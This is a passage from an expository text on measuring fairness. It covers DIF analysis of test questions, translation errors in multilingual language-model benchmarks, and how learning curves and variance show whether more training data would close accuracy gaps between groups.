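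This question's value of 1.9 is large enough for the top category, but its standard error is 0.8. The value is significantly above zero (p of about 0.02) but not significantly above 1, so the question counts as moderate. If the same percentages had come from about 400 people instead of 200, the question would have reached the top category.

The method can miss a question that favours group A among weak test-takers and group B among strong ones, because the two effects may cancel out. Logistic regression can detect this pattern. The evaluator fits the three equations used earlier to test for differential prediction, with the answer to one question as the outcome and the total score as the predictor, and checks whether the slopes differ between groups. With either method, an evaluator who tests many questions needs to correct for multiple testing.

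### Matching people on a score that may be biased

This procedure treats people with the same total score as equally able, but the total includes the questions under suspicion. If several of these questions are biased against group B, its members will have lower totals than they should, and the evaluator will compare them with less able people from group A. The biased questions will then look fairer than they are, and sound questions may appear to favour group B.

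One response is to purify the total. The evaluator tests every question, removes the flagged ones from the total, matches people again on the remaining questions, and repeats until the list of flagged questions stops changing. Another is to match people only on a set of anchor questions that the evaluator has independent reason to trust. Purifying works well if most of the questions are sound, and using anchors works well if the anchors are sound.

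Neither helps if the bias affects the whole test. Suppose a bad translation makes 19 of 20 questions harder by the same amount and leaves one unchanged. Group B's totals will fall, the 19 faulty questions will seem normal for people with those totals, and the DIF analysis will flag the sound question for favouring group B. A DIF analysis shows only which questions are unusually hard or easy for a group compared with the other questions. To detect a fault that all the questions share, the evaluator needs evidence from outside the test, such as a second measure of the same ability or a review by people who know the group's language and schooling.

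### What makes a flagged question unfair

A question can show DIF and still belong in the test. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) describes how researchers trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of 42,180 questions written for American state examinations in English and mathematics, then looked for the words the predictions depended on. Many of those words came from minor topics that the examiners had included on purpose. For example, if one group is relatively weak at geometry, geometry questions will show DIF when the total score consists mostly of algebra. Deleting them would hide a real difference in knowledge that the test was supposed to measure. The researchers suggest that this may be why expert reviewers so often find nothing wrong with flagged questions.

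In 2026, Youmi Suk and Weicong Lyu proposed a causal account of item fairness in which group membership can affect an answer along two paths. One path runs through ability. A group may have had worse schooling, and so have less ability and give more wrong answers. This path is permissible because the test exists to measure ability. The other path runs directly from group to answer with ability held fixed, and it is unfair. To judge an item, one therefore asks how the same person would have answered if they had belonged to the other group and had the same ability.

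Suk (2026) argues in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* that ordinary DIF statistics can show that a disparity exists but not why, however much data the evaluator has. They mix the direct effect of group membership on answers with differences in ability and with outside factors related to both group and answers. Matching on total scores controls for ability only imperfectly, because the scores contain error. Outside factors can also produce DIF. Suppose poorer families are concentrated in a region where schools skip a topic. A question on that topic will show DIF by income, even though a poor child and a rich child from the same school would do equally well on it.

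The causal account requires an evaluator to state which of these is happening, but it relies on assumptions that can't be derived from the test results. Someone has to draw the correct causal graph, measure the outside factors and decide which paths are legitimate. For example, whether vocabulary counts as part of mathematical ability depends on what the examiners want to know.

### When a language model takes the test

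In the screening example, the AI model was the measuring instrument and people were its subjects. In a benchmark, the questions are the instrument and the language model is the subject. If the same questions exist in English and Swahili, the evaluator can test whether both versions are equally hard for models of the same ability.

In human testing, a person usually can't be moved from one group to another, but a model can answer every question in both languages. The counterfactual in Suk and Lyu's account can therefore be tested directly, by giving both versions to the same unchanged model. The results also come in matched pairs, as in the earlier comparison of English and French.

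Translating a test changes both the test and what a model needs to take it. If a model solves a problem in English but fails it in Swahili, the translation may be wrong, or the question may depend on knowledge that is less often written about in Swahili. Or the model may understand Swahili poorly, perhaps because its developers had little Swahili text to train it on. Only this last problem is a weakness in the model's grasp of the language.

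Dialects raise the same problem, but it is easier to overlook. In African American English, "he be working" means that he usually works, not that he is working now. Someone who doesn't speak the dialect might rewrite "he is working" as "he be working" and change the question without noticing. A model that understood the dialect could then lose marks for a correct answer. Speakers of the dialect should therefore check that each rewritten question still has the same answer.

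### Errors in translated benchmarks

Recent audits have found errors in many translated benchmarks, often in large numbers. Many of these audits concern MMLU, a collection of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) started from machine translations and produced versions in 42 languages. Professional reviewers in four languages changed 38.5% of the translations they checked. Volunteers in eleven other languages changed 17.7%, but the researchers attribute the difference to how much time each group had, not to better translations.

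*Recovered in Translation* (2026) criticizes Global-MMLU because people corrected only about 20% of its machine-translated text, and because the translation program handled questions and answers separately, so in languages such as Ukrainian they don't always fit together grammatically. Tests labeled "human-translated" may also be poorly translated. Hindi speakers working on *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) thought that the Hindi version of MMMLU, a professional translation released by OpenAI, read like old machine translation. In a blind comparison of 50 examples, a new translation by Gemini 2.5 Pro won 45% of their votes and an edited version of the original won 38%, leaving about 17% for the original.

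In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), an audit of Icelandic tests, reviewers judged less than 10% of a small sample of machine-translated MMLU questions valid, though they often disagreed. *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026) used a language model to screen 300 translations into six Indian languages and flagged about one in five for an error that could affect the answer. Native speakers had yet to confirm these errors. Under the protocol for that check, they judge whether a competent student who saw only the translation and the image could reach the same correct answer.

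Developers can also introduce faults when they assemble a benchmark. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, 2026) checked five tests translated into 20 European languages. In HellaSwag, a test of common sense, 327 of 10,042 questions had blank answer options in at least one language. In ARC, a science test, the worked examples shown to the model before each question came from a mixture of easy and hard questions in every language except English. A model could therefore score worse in all 20 languages for a reason unrelated to its ability in them.

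In the study of translation errors described earlier, GPT-5.2 flagged at least one error in 63% of the translated cases. Thellmann and colleagues estimated that these errors lowered the average accuracy of the eight models tested by about 4.3 points. This estimate is rough because the errors GPT-5.2 flagged only partly matched those marked by professional translators, and because long or intricate questions may be both harder to translate and harder to solve in any other language. The models' ranking hardly changed when the researchers removed the estimated effect of the errors. A translated benchmark can therefore rank models correctly and still exaggerate the gap between languages.

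Correcting the questions and running the test again gives stronger evidence. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (2026) did this for tasks in which a model searches the web and reads files. Human corrections raised the scores of three leading models by 10.9 to 32.7 points across five languages. The smallest remaining gap with English was 3.1 points, but the gap for Arabic was as large as 30.3. The models may be weaker in Arabic, or the web may have less of the relevant information in Arabic. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), cleaning a benchmark shifted accuracy most in the languages whose questions had been most flawed, so some of the original differences between Indian languages came from flaws in the test.

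How researchers look for errors can affect the result. Peter and colleagues, who nearly closed GPT-5's gap between English and French, searched mainly among questions that most strong models had failed. They retranslated these and tested them again until models could solve them. This finds mistakes efficiently but favours changes that raise scores. One German problem said "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday", but most models guessed the intended meaning and solved it, so the researchers found the mistake only by reading the question. This objection does not apply to their changes to the scoring program. On the original Bengali questions, Google's Gemma 3 27B's score rose from 45.2% to 86.4%, mostly because the program could now read Bengali numerals.

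Writing new questions in each language avoids translation errors but brings other problems. In the Indian audit, the part of one benchmark written by native authors contained substantially more flagged cases than the translated part. The questions are also no longer paired across languages, so a lower score in one language may mean only that its authors wrote harder questions.

### Questions that depend on local knowledge

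Even a perfectly translated question can be a poor test for people who speak the language. Singh and colleagues had 200 annotators examine 2,850 MMLU questions and found that 28% required cultural or regional knowledge, or familiarity with a dialect of English. The share was 68% in the humanities and about 3% in science and mathematics. Of the questions that required regional knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe.

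These questions don't necessarily create a gap between languages. A question about the US Constitution requires the same fact in English and Hindi, and the same model answers both. The gap grows only if the model has trouble applying what it learned in English when answering in Hindi. Singh and colleagues found some sign of this. For widely used languages, the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across languages averaged 3.9 points on culture-bound questions and 3.2 on other questions.

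They also found that model rankings changed more on the culture-bound questions, with an average of 5.7 changes per language against 3.4 on the others. But they compared both sets of rankings with the ranking on all 2,850 questions, 72% of which are not culture-bound. The ranking on that 72% would be closer to the full ranking even if culture made no difference. The culture-bound set is also smaller, so its rankings are noisier. A fairer comparison would use random subsets of equal size with the same mix of subjects.

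The more serious problem is that the score doesn't measure local knowledge. A model could answer every translated question correctly in Swahili and still know little about Kenyan law or Tanzanian schools. An evaluator can set the culture-bound questions aside to compare how well a model reasons in Swahili and English, but testing whether it is useful in Kenya requires questions written for that purpose.

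### Too few models and too few questions

DIF analysis was designed for examinations with thousands of candidates, but there are far fewer independent language models. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave translated benchmarks to about 100 models. For each language, they estimated every question's difficulty, used the quarter of questions with the most stable difficulty rankings as anchors, and tested whether the others had become harder or easier than in English. On a set of 250 school mathematics problems, an average of 48.3% of the tested questions showed significant DIF, ranging from 34% to 63% across ten languages. On Global-MMLU the average was 31.8%, and Swahili was highest at 69%.

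The average shift on the mathematics problems was 1.14 in log-odds, enough to reduce a model's chance of success from 50% to 24%. On the ETS scale this is about 2.7, well above the threshold for a large difference. But part of this figure is noise, because the researchers averaged the sizes of the shifts regardless of direction. Random errors therefore raise the average instead of cancelling out.

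The share of flagged questions may also be too high because many of the models are closely related. They provide less information than the same number of independent models would, so the standard errors are probably too small. Dhar and colleagues also used only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, a rough measure of size, and different questions may be hard for larger models. The strongest models now solve nearly all of these mathematics problems in every language, and a question that every model gets right can't reveal DIF.

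With only 16 independent models, there is very little evidence about any single question. For the difference between languages to be significant at the 5% level, at least six models would have to solve the question in one language and fail it in the other, with none doing the reverse. After a Bonferroni correction for 250 questions, the minimum rises from six to 14.

More models would not solve the problem of circular matching. Dhar and colleagues note that matching on ability is ill-defined here, because the language itself affects how well models do overall. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, make the difficulty explicit in a study of how models respond to harmful requests in ten languages. Their model includes

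chance of success = logistic[discrimination × (ability − item difficulty − language difficulty − item-by-language gap)]

with a further adjustment for how each model copes with each language. If we add 1 to the difficulty of Swahili and subtract 1 from every question's Swahili gap, the predictions stay exactly the same. The data alone therefore can't separate a language that models find hard from a test whose questions are all badly translated into it. Zhang and colleagues get an answer by choosing 40 of their 315 requests as anchors and assuming that most of the other gaps are close to zero.

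The analysis used 61 versions of 16 underlying models and was repeated with just the 16 to check that near-copies had not skewed the results. Automatic ratings of translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the item-by-language gaps, though severe mistranslations produced some of the largest gaps. This is compatible with the larger effects in other studies, because when translations into a language are uniformly poor, the statistical model treats the harm as part of the language's overall difficulty, so it doesn't show up in those gaps.

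The evaluator also has to allow for the choice of questions. Suppose a model solves 225 of 250 problems in English and 210 in Swahili, a gap of 6 points. It solves 20 only in English and 5 only in Swahili. The standard error of the paired gap is

√(20 + 5 − (20 − 5)²/250) / 250 ≈ 2.0 points

The 95% interval runs from about 2 to 10 points. If the evaluator ignored the pairing, the standard error would be 3.0 points and the interval would run from about 0 to 12.

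Testing more models on the same 250 problems makes the average gap on those problems more precise, but it is weak evidence about other problems. A mistranslated question can cause errors in all the models at once. Thellmann and colleagues had nearly 5,000 answers but only 651 translated questions, some of which were versions of the same English original. They therefore bootstrapped by resampling the English originals, each with all its translations and answers, just as an evaluator would resample whole patients.

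### Human tests for language models

Measurement invariance also matters when researchers compare models with people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that a human personality or intelligence test is not a valid measure of a language model until someone has shown that the items work the same way for models and people. Psychologists choose and score these items using data from a particular human population, which doesn't include models.

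Similar average scores are weak evidence that test items measure the same thing in each group. Personality questionnaires typically include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and reverse the scoring of one. A model that gives the same answer to everything will therefore score near the middle of the scale, where the human average also tends to be. A better check is to compare the factor loadings, which show how strongly each item is related to the underlying trait. If talkativeness and sociability are correlated in people but not in a model's answers, the questionnaire isn't measuring extraversion in the model.

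Sühr and colleagues extend the argument to comparisons between models. MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so training a model on law could raise its total score much more than training it on chemistry, without making it more generally intelligent. They also ask what a representative sample of models would be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are modified versions of a few originals.

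Sühr and colleagues attribute the opposing view, that benchmarks only need to rank models, to the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. Researchers who rebuilt well-known image tests from scratch found that accuracy changed but the order of the models stayed much the same. Sühr and colleagues accept using benchmarks to rank models. But stable rankings are little help in comparing languages, because a gap between English and Swahili is a difference between two accuracy figures, and accuracy changed on the rebuilt tests.

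This objection applies most strongly to claims about traits such as intelligence. An evaluator who reports only that a model solves fewer school mathematics problems in Swahili than in English doesn't need to show that models have mathematical ability in the human sense. The evaluator still needs to show that the problems have the same meaning in both languages and that the scoring program reads both sets of answers correctly.

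## Finding out whether more training data would close the gap

More training data from a group will help only if a shortage of data is causing the model's errors. The evaluator can't infer this from the group's small share of the training set, since a model can perform badly on a rare group for other reasons. After fixing any faulty labels and test questions, the evaluator has to find out how the model's error on the group changes with the amount of data.

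### Noise, misfit and variance

To split a group's error into the noise, misfit and variance described earlier, Chen and colleagues start with individual people. They compare each person's typical prediction, averaged over models trained on many different samples, with the best possible prediction, which uses the true risk among everyone with the same recorded inputs.

Suppose 30% of people with a certain patient's inputs have a disease. The model's typical prediction for this patient is 40%, and predictions from single training samples have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The expected squared error is

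noise + misfit + variance = 0.3 × 0.7 + (0.4 − 0.3)² + 0.2² = 0.21 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.26

Only better information about the patient, such as a blood test, could reduce the noise of 0.21. A more flexible model might remove the misfit of 0.01, and more training cases would reduce the variance of 0.04. Averaging each of these over everyone in a group gives the group's noise, misfit and variance.

A remedy for one part can make another worse. Training a separate model for each group should reduce misfit, but when Chen and colleagues tried it, both groups' error rates rose because each model had fewer training cases.

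With yes-or-no predictions, variance can lower the error. Suppose a patient's inputs point to illness, but 60% of training samples produce a model that misses it. The typical prediction is wrong, but because of variance, 40% of the models are right. If more data made the models agree without removing the misfit, all of them would miss the illness. It is therefore safer to study the squared error of the scores as well as the share of wrong decisions.

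Noise and misfit are hard to tell apart because both remain however many cases the model learns from. Measuring noise directly would require many people with identical inputs, and when there are dozens of inputs, hardly any two people match on all of them. Comparing two models is easier because the noise is the same for both. If group B's squared error, after subtracting variance, is 0.20 with a simple model and 0.17 with a flexible one, the simple model's misfit must be at least 0.03. The remaining 0.17 could be noise or misfit that the two models share. The noise cancels exactly only for squared error, because with yes-or-no decisions its contribution depends partly on the model.

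Noise can be invisible in image datasets. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, point out that large image models fit their training images almost perfectly. Most datasets also record only one label per image, so disagreements between labellers don't show. The gap between groups therefore appears to be nearly all variance. But if two doctors would read the same scan differently, a model can't learn from more scans which reading the test set contains, so some of this apparent variance would remain however much data was added. Collecting a second label for a few hundred images from each group would show how common such disagreements are.

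### Retraining the model

The evaluator can estimate variance by bootstrapping the training set, training a new model on each of perhaps twenty resamples and recording every model's prediction for each person in the test set. If five such models predict risks of 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% for one person, the squared distances from the average of 40% add up to 0.10. Dividing by four, one less than the number of models, gives a variance of 0.025.

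The evaluator then averages these figures within each group. If the average variance is 0.025 in group B and 0.005 in group A, and the groups' squared errors are 0.18 and 0.12, variance accounts for 0.02 of the 0.06 gap. More data of the same kind could remove at most about a third of the gap, unless it also let the developers use a model with less misfit.

Predictions also vary when the training data stay the same, because training involves random choices such as the model's starting values and the order in which it processes the cases. A number called the seed determines these choices. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network 50 times to predict income from US census data. The gap in error rates between men and women varied widely from run to run, much more than overall performance did. Most of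 the variation came from the order of the cases and very little from the starting values. The predictions were least stable for under-represented groups.

The last examples a model is trained on influence it the most. Ganesh and colleagues could shrink or widen the gap by choosing the order of the data for one final pass, with little effect on overall performance. So if a developer trains many models and publishes the one with the smallest gap, that gap may be due to luck rather than a better method.

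Variation between runs can be much larger than the uncertainty that evaluators usually report. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recognition model six times on the same 460 hours of speech, changing only the random seed. For Black speakers, the group with the most errors, the share of words the model got wrong differed by 4.68 percentage points between the best and worst runs. The 95% interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide.

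Those two figures understate the difference, because six values usually span about 2.5 standard deviations, while a 95% interval spans nearly four standard errors. When both are expressed as standard deviations, the variation between runs was about four times the sampling error. However, the interval may be too narrow, because the dataset doesn't identify speakers, so the calculation had to treat every clip as independent.

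A larger test set doesn't reduce this variation. Ginjala and colleagues increased the number of clips with known accents in a second dataset from 2,333 to 8,998. The interval for the ratio between the worst and best groups' error rates became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation across seeds barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.22. The usual quality check, which tests the model on held-out speech similar to the training data, would not have revealed the problem either. The six runs differed by 0.04 points on that speech and by 8.57 on the second dataset.

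Retraining with different seeds measures only part of the variance, because every run learns from the same cases. Resampling the training data captures the rest. If most of the variance comes from the seed, averaging the predictions of several runs may help the group without any new data. If it comes mainly from which cases are in the sample, there is a stronger reason to collect more.

### Learning curves for each group

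A learning curve shows how error falls as the training set grows. Researchers often describe it with the formula

error = floor + a × n^(−b)

where n is the number of training cases. The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and it combines noise with any misfit that more data can't remove. The number a sets how much error a shortage of data adds, and b sets how quickly that part shrinks.

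Suppose group B has 1,000 training cases and an error rate of about 14%. Two quite different curves, both with b = 0.5, fit that data point.

| Training cases from group B | Floor 8%, a = 2 | Floor 13%, a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20.6% | 15.5% |
| 500 | 16.9% | 14.8% |
| 1,000 (now) | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 16,000 | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| 40,000 | 9.0% | 13.2% |

Collecting 40,000 cases would cut the error to 9% if the floor is 8%, but would barely reduce it if the floor is 13%. The evaluator can tell the two curves apart without collecting more data, by discarding three quarters of group B's cases and training the model again. The error should rise to about 21% if the floor is 8% and to about 16% if it is 13%.

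The gap also depends on group A's curve. Suppose group A has 16,000 training cases and an error rate of 9.6%, which makes the current gap 4.7 points. Giving group B 16,000 cases too would close the gap if group B's floor is 8%, but would leave a gap of 3.7 points if its floor is 13%. When base rates differ, the evaluator should fit separate curves for sensitivity and specificity, because the mix of sick and healthy people affects overall error.

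A small test set makes the comparison less precise. Suppose one model is trained on 1,000 cases and another on 250, and only one of the two is right on 12% of group B's 250 test cases. The standard error of the rise in error is then about 2 points, so an evaluator trying to distinguish a rise of 6.3 points from one of 1.3 would often succeed, but not always. Drawing the 250 training cases many times and averaging the results removes the chance variation from a single draw, but not the variation from which people are in the test set.

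Predicting far beyond the existing data is much less reliable than this test. A curve with no floor, with *b* = 0.264 and *a* set to match today's error, stays within 0.3 percentage points of the curve with the 8% floor between 250 and 1,000 cases. At 40,000 cases, it predicts an error of 5.4%, while the curve with the floor predicts 9%. Retraining on fewer cases can show that the error is still falling, but not where it will stop. The evaluator should therefore report a range of curves that fit the results and check the forecast after collecting part of the new data.

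The gap may not shrink steadily as data is added, either. An appendix by Chen and colleagues shows that two groups' learning curves can cross twice, so extra data could close a gap, reverse it, and later reverse it again.

### The 2018 experiments

In Chen and colleagues' census experiment, a tenfold increase in training data cut the gap between men and women in missed high earners by 40%, averaged over 50 trials. With all the training data, the model missed about 39% of the men who earned more than $50,000 and 45% of the women, a gap of 6 points. The fitted curves suggested that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 points.

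The model wrongly predicted a high income for 11% of the lower-earning men and 3% of the lower-earning women. The fitted gap in these false alarms with unlimited data was also about 8 points, so more data of the same kind might narrow the other gap and leave this one unchanged. Given the findings of Pfohl and colleagues, we would expect some difference between men and women, because 30% of the men and only 10% of the women had high incomes.

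Chen and colleagues then looked for people about whom the model lacked information. Among executives and managers with high incomes, it missed 41% of the women and 16% of the men. Among people with high incomes in other jobs, it missed 54% of the women and 46% of the men. The recorded variables may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, so the researchers suggested dividing executive and managerial jobs into finer categories.

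In a study that used doctors' and nurses' notes to predict deaths in intensive care, error rates for cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. The learning curves suggested that data from more patients would not help, so the researchers recommended adding other information, such as laboratory results.

For book reviews, increasing the whole training set reduced the errors for books by men and by women but left the difference between them. When the researchers kept the number of reviews of books by men fixed and added only reviews of books by women, the error for books by women fell well below the error for books by men. This result is better evidence for targeted collection than the fitted floors, which were about 0.001 for both groups. A squared error of 0.001 would mean predicting ratings to within about 0.03 stars, which is implausible because people who write similar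 reviews don't always give the same rating.

### Which group the new data should come from

A model can learn about one group from another group's data. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, therefore extended the learning curve to include both:

error = s × (cases from the group)^(−p) + t × (all cases)^(−q) + floor

If t is zero, only the group's own cases help, as when the developers train a separate model for each group. If s is zero, data from any group help equally. Judging by the fitted curves for skin images, data from patients under 55 seemed to do little for accuracy on older patients, while data from older patients improved accuracy on younger ones.

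The formula implies that developers should often give a small group a larger share of the training data than it has of the population, even if they care only about overall accuracy. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population, both groups have the same s and floor, and p is 0.5. Overall error is then lowest when about 19% of the training data comes from the small group, because an extra case reduces a group's error more when the group has few cases.

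Rolf and colleagues tested whether a small pilot study could guide data collection. They fitted curves to 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres and used them to calculate which mix would give the lowest error for the worse-served genre. On average, this mix did better than equal shares or the genres' natural proportions, but the recommendations varied widely between pilot samples. For a training set eight times the size of the pilot, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82% across ten pilot samples.

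Later experiments found that a group's share of the training data sometimes makes no difference. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied this share from 0% to 100% while keeping the total number of cases constant. A chest X-ray model was as accurate for older patients when none of its training images came from them as when all of its training images did. But a skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when it had trained on none from that source. The researchers cite two earlier imaging studies in which performance on women stayed the same, or sometimes fell, as the share of women in the training data rose.

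Because the total was constant, every image added for one group replaced an image from the other. The X-ray result therefore shows that younger patients' images were about as useful as older patients' images. It doesn't show that older patients had enough data, since more images of patients of any age might still have helped them. The models had also already been trained on a random sample of all groups before the experiment, and the main tests changed only their final layer. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch, the effects were up to ten times as large.

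They found that a group's share of the training data tended to matter more when the model represented the groups more differently internally. They measured this difference between people from two groups who had the same diagnosis, on a scale from 0 (the model's internal representations of the two groups have the same distribution) to 1 (the distributions don't overlap).

The paper also proves that changing the shares can alter a group's accuracy by at most twice this distance, plus any change in overall accuracy. This limit is too loose to be of much use. In a test with handwritten digits, the distance between low and high digits was 0.17, which would allow a change of 34 points. The observed correlation is more useful because an evaluator with access to the model's internal representations can check it before anyone collects data.

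### Adding data from other places

When a hospital has no more records of its own to add, developers often add records from elsewhere, whose patients may differ from the hospital's. In the skin image data that Rolf and colleagues used, 16,965 images were for training. One study supplied 7,401 images, all of them showing harmless lesions. Leaving that study out of training raised the model's AUC on the other studies' images from 0.890 to 0.905.

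In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested the effect of adding data from other hospitals, using intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another, and measured the change in accuracy for each ethnic group. At one hospital, adding data from any other hospital improved accuracy overall and for Black and white patients, but nearly always reduced it for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "other". Neither the number of patients added from a group nor their similarity to the hospital's own patients predicted whether the group would benefit.

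The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the best, median and worst choice of added hospital. "Recalibrated" means the researchers also adjusted the model's scores to match outcomes in a separate sample.

| | Black | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 | +6.1 | +2.3 |
| Median | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Worst | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Best, recalibrated | +3.4 | +8.7 | +2.8 |
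| Median, recalibrated | +1.5 | +0.1 | +2.2 |
| Worst, recalibrated | −5.9 | −13.0 | +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that combining data selection with recalibration gives better worst-case results, but in their table this is true only for white patients.

Chance could explain much of the spread. Each test set had 400 patients, and at one hospital fewer than 2% of them, about seven people, were Black. If chance moved each result by about 2.5 points, then among twelve additions of data with no real effect, the best would on average show a gain of about 4 points and the worst a loss of about 4, much like the figures for Black patients. In a second dataset, the largest fall was 4.2 points, among just 17 Black patients in urgent care. The study is good evidence that a bigger dataset doesn't reliably help every group, but weaker evidence that any particular hospital's data did harm.

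The only measure that predicted the effect was the difference between how often the model predicted the outcome in a group and how often the outcome occurred. Accuracy tended to rise when the added data reduced this difference. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that predicts the outcome for 30% of a group when it occurs in 10% must be wrong about at least 20% of the group. But the difference is easy to calculate, and if it is large, recalibration may be worth trying before collecting more data, provided there are enough cases from the group to do it reliably.

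### What an outside evaluator can learn

Someone who can't retrain a model can't measure its variance directly. Asking it the same question several times doesn't measure variance either, because the answers all come from one trained model. FairTree tests the scatter of a model's errors, but that scatter doesn't separate variance from noise.

The evaluator can still look for a better model. If another model makes clearly fewer errors for group B on new cases with the same inputs, the original model's extra errors were avoidable and can't be noise. A simple model trained on a few hundred of the evaluator's own cases might be enough to show this. Failing to beat the original proves little, because both models could lack data. Even if the simple model succeeds, the evaluator won't know whether the original suffered from misfit or too little data.

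The evaluator can also ask the developers for evidence that is cheap for them to produce:

- the number of training cases from each group, and where they came from
- results by group for every training run, not just the published one
- results by group after training on a quarter and a half of the data

If the developers trained the model only once, saved copies from late in training may help them estimate how much the gap would vary between runs. Ganesh and colleagues found that the gap varied about as much between successive passes through the data in one run as it did between separate runs. They tested this on small networks trained for 300 passes, so the result may not apply to a model trained for only one or two.

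Outsiders can estimate how language model performance grows with scale by comparing public models of different sizes. Ruan (2024) did this with about 100 public models, without training any, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. An evaluator could do the same for each language or dialect. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale (2023)* argues for reporting results separately by group, since a steady improvement in the average can hide groups whose results diverge.

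Results so far on model size vary between model families. *Ticket-Bench* (2025), a multilingual test of AI agents, found that the largest models were more consistent across languages in two families, GPT-OSS and one branch of Qwen3. In Qwen2.5, xLAM-2 and the other branch of Qwen3, the differences between languages grew with model size. Larger models also tend to differ from smaller ones in training data and methods, so neither pattern shows what effect more text in a particular language would have.

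How a test selects its questions can also make small models look especially weak in a dialect. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports accuracy on questions that each model had answered correctly in Standard American English. When the MMLU questions were in Singaporean English, the small Gemma 2B still answered 78.5% correctly, and the larger Mistral 7B answered 90.0% correctly. But more of a weaker model's original correct answers are lucky guesses, and it will lose some of those after any rewording. Rewording the questions in standard English and comparing the losses would show how much of the loss comes from the dialect.

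### Large pretrained models

Developers build most large models in two stages. They pretrain a model on a huge general collection of text or images, then fine-tune it for particular tasks. They can rarely afford to repeat the pretraining dozens of times. Ganesh and colleagues cite a cost of about $450,000 to train a single model of the quality of GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

Researchers can study smaller models instead. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 language models with matched computing budgets to track how gaps between test populations change with scale. Controlled experiments like this avoid the mixture of causes that complicates comparisons of public models. Applying the results to the largest models still means extending the curves a long way, which carries the same risk as in the example of the two floors.

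It is also harder to say how much data a group has. A language model's ability in Swahili may depend on Swahili text, on text in related languages, and on facts it learned in English. In Rolf and colleagues' formula, the term for all cases could matter more than the term for the group's own cases. If so, a language with little text of its own may gain from general improvements in the model, and the number of documents in that language would be a poor guide to whether adding more would help.

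Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to repeat, and runs can differ widely even when they start from the same pretrained model, as the speech experiment showed. Ginjala and colleagues also found that more data doesn't always reduce these differences. The spread across seeds grew by 37% between 100 and 460 hours of speech. Going from 460 to 960 hours greatly reduced the influence of the seed relative to another design choice, but the added speech was also more varied.

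Alloula and colleagues balanced the fine-tuning data for two medical models that had each already been trained on more than a million images. Balancing by gender or race had little effect, but balancing by procedure type or X-ray angle raised the groups' average accuracy by 2 or 3 points, as expected from the distances between the models' representations. For such models, a shortage of side-view X-rays may matter more than a shortage of images from women.

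A developer can therefore run the learning-curve test on fine-tuning alone, with 250, 500 and 1,000 cases from the group and several seeds at each size. If the group's error is still falling at 1,000 cases, collecting more is probably worthwhile. If the curve is flat, more fine-tuning data of that kind probably won't help, but the pretraining data could still include too little from the group.

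## Deciding what is unfair and what to do when the evidence is weak

A group's extra errors can be unfair even when scarce training data caused them, because scarcity is a cause and unfairness is a judgment about how people have treated each other. Developers may still be relieved when the checks point to scarcity, since a shortage sounds more like an accident than bias does.

### Whether scarcity excuses a gap

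The argument for excusing the gap is that nobody intended it and more data would fix it. On this view, the developers trained the model the same way on everyone's records but had fewer from one group, so the sensible response is to collect more instead of accusing anyone. In the meantime, an imperfect model may still be the best help the group can get.

Critics reply that people chose which hospitals to approach, which languages to include and when to stop collecting data. Until someone collects the missing data, members of the group bear the extra errors and the developers keep the money they saved by collecting less.

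The argument that more data would close an accuracy gap helps the model's critics more than its defenders. If the developers could afford the data needed to close the gap, they are choosing to leave it open. If some of the gap would remain however much data they collected, scarcity neither explains nor excuses that part. The developers' intentions are relevant to blame, but a patient whose illness the model missed is harmed whether or not they intended the gap.

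US employment rules take a middle position. Under the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), issued by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and other federal agencies, an employer whose test screens out more of one group should generally study whether the test predicts that group's performance fairly. If the group is too small for such a study, the employer may keep using an otherwise valid test, unless discriminatory employment practices caused the shortage. An employer may therefore keep the test if it has few Black workers because few Black people live nearby, but not if it has few because it turned Black applicants away. Once the group is large enough, the employer should do the study.

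### Three cases

A lack of data is the strongest excuse for lower accuracy when a disease is rare. If only 300 people in a country have the disease, the developers can't find 3,000 there, and nobody chose the shortage. But they may have been able to combine records from several countries, and they still decide whether to offer the model to these patients. Even if no one is to blame for the shortage, the developers are responsible for warning doctors about it.

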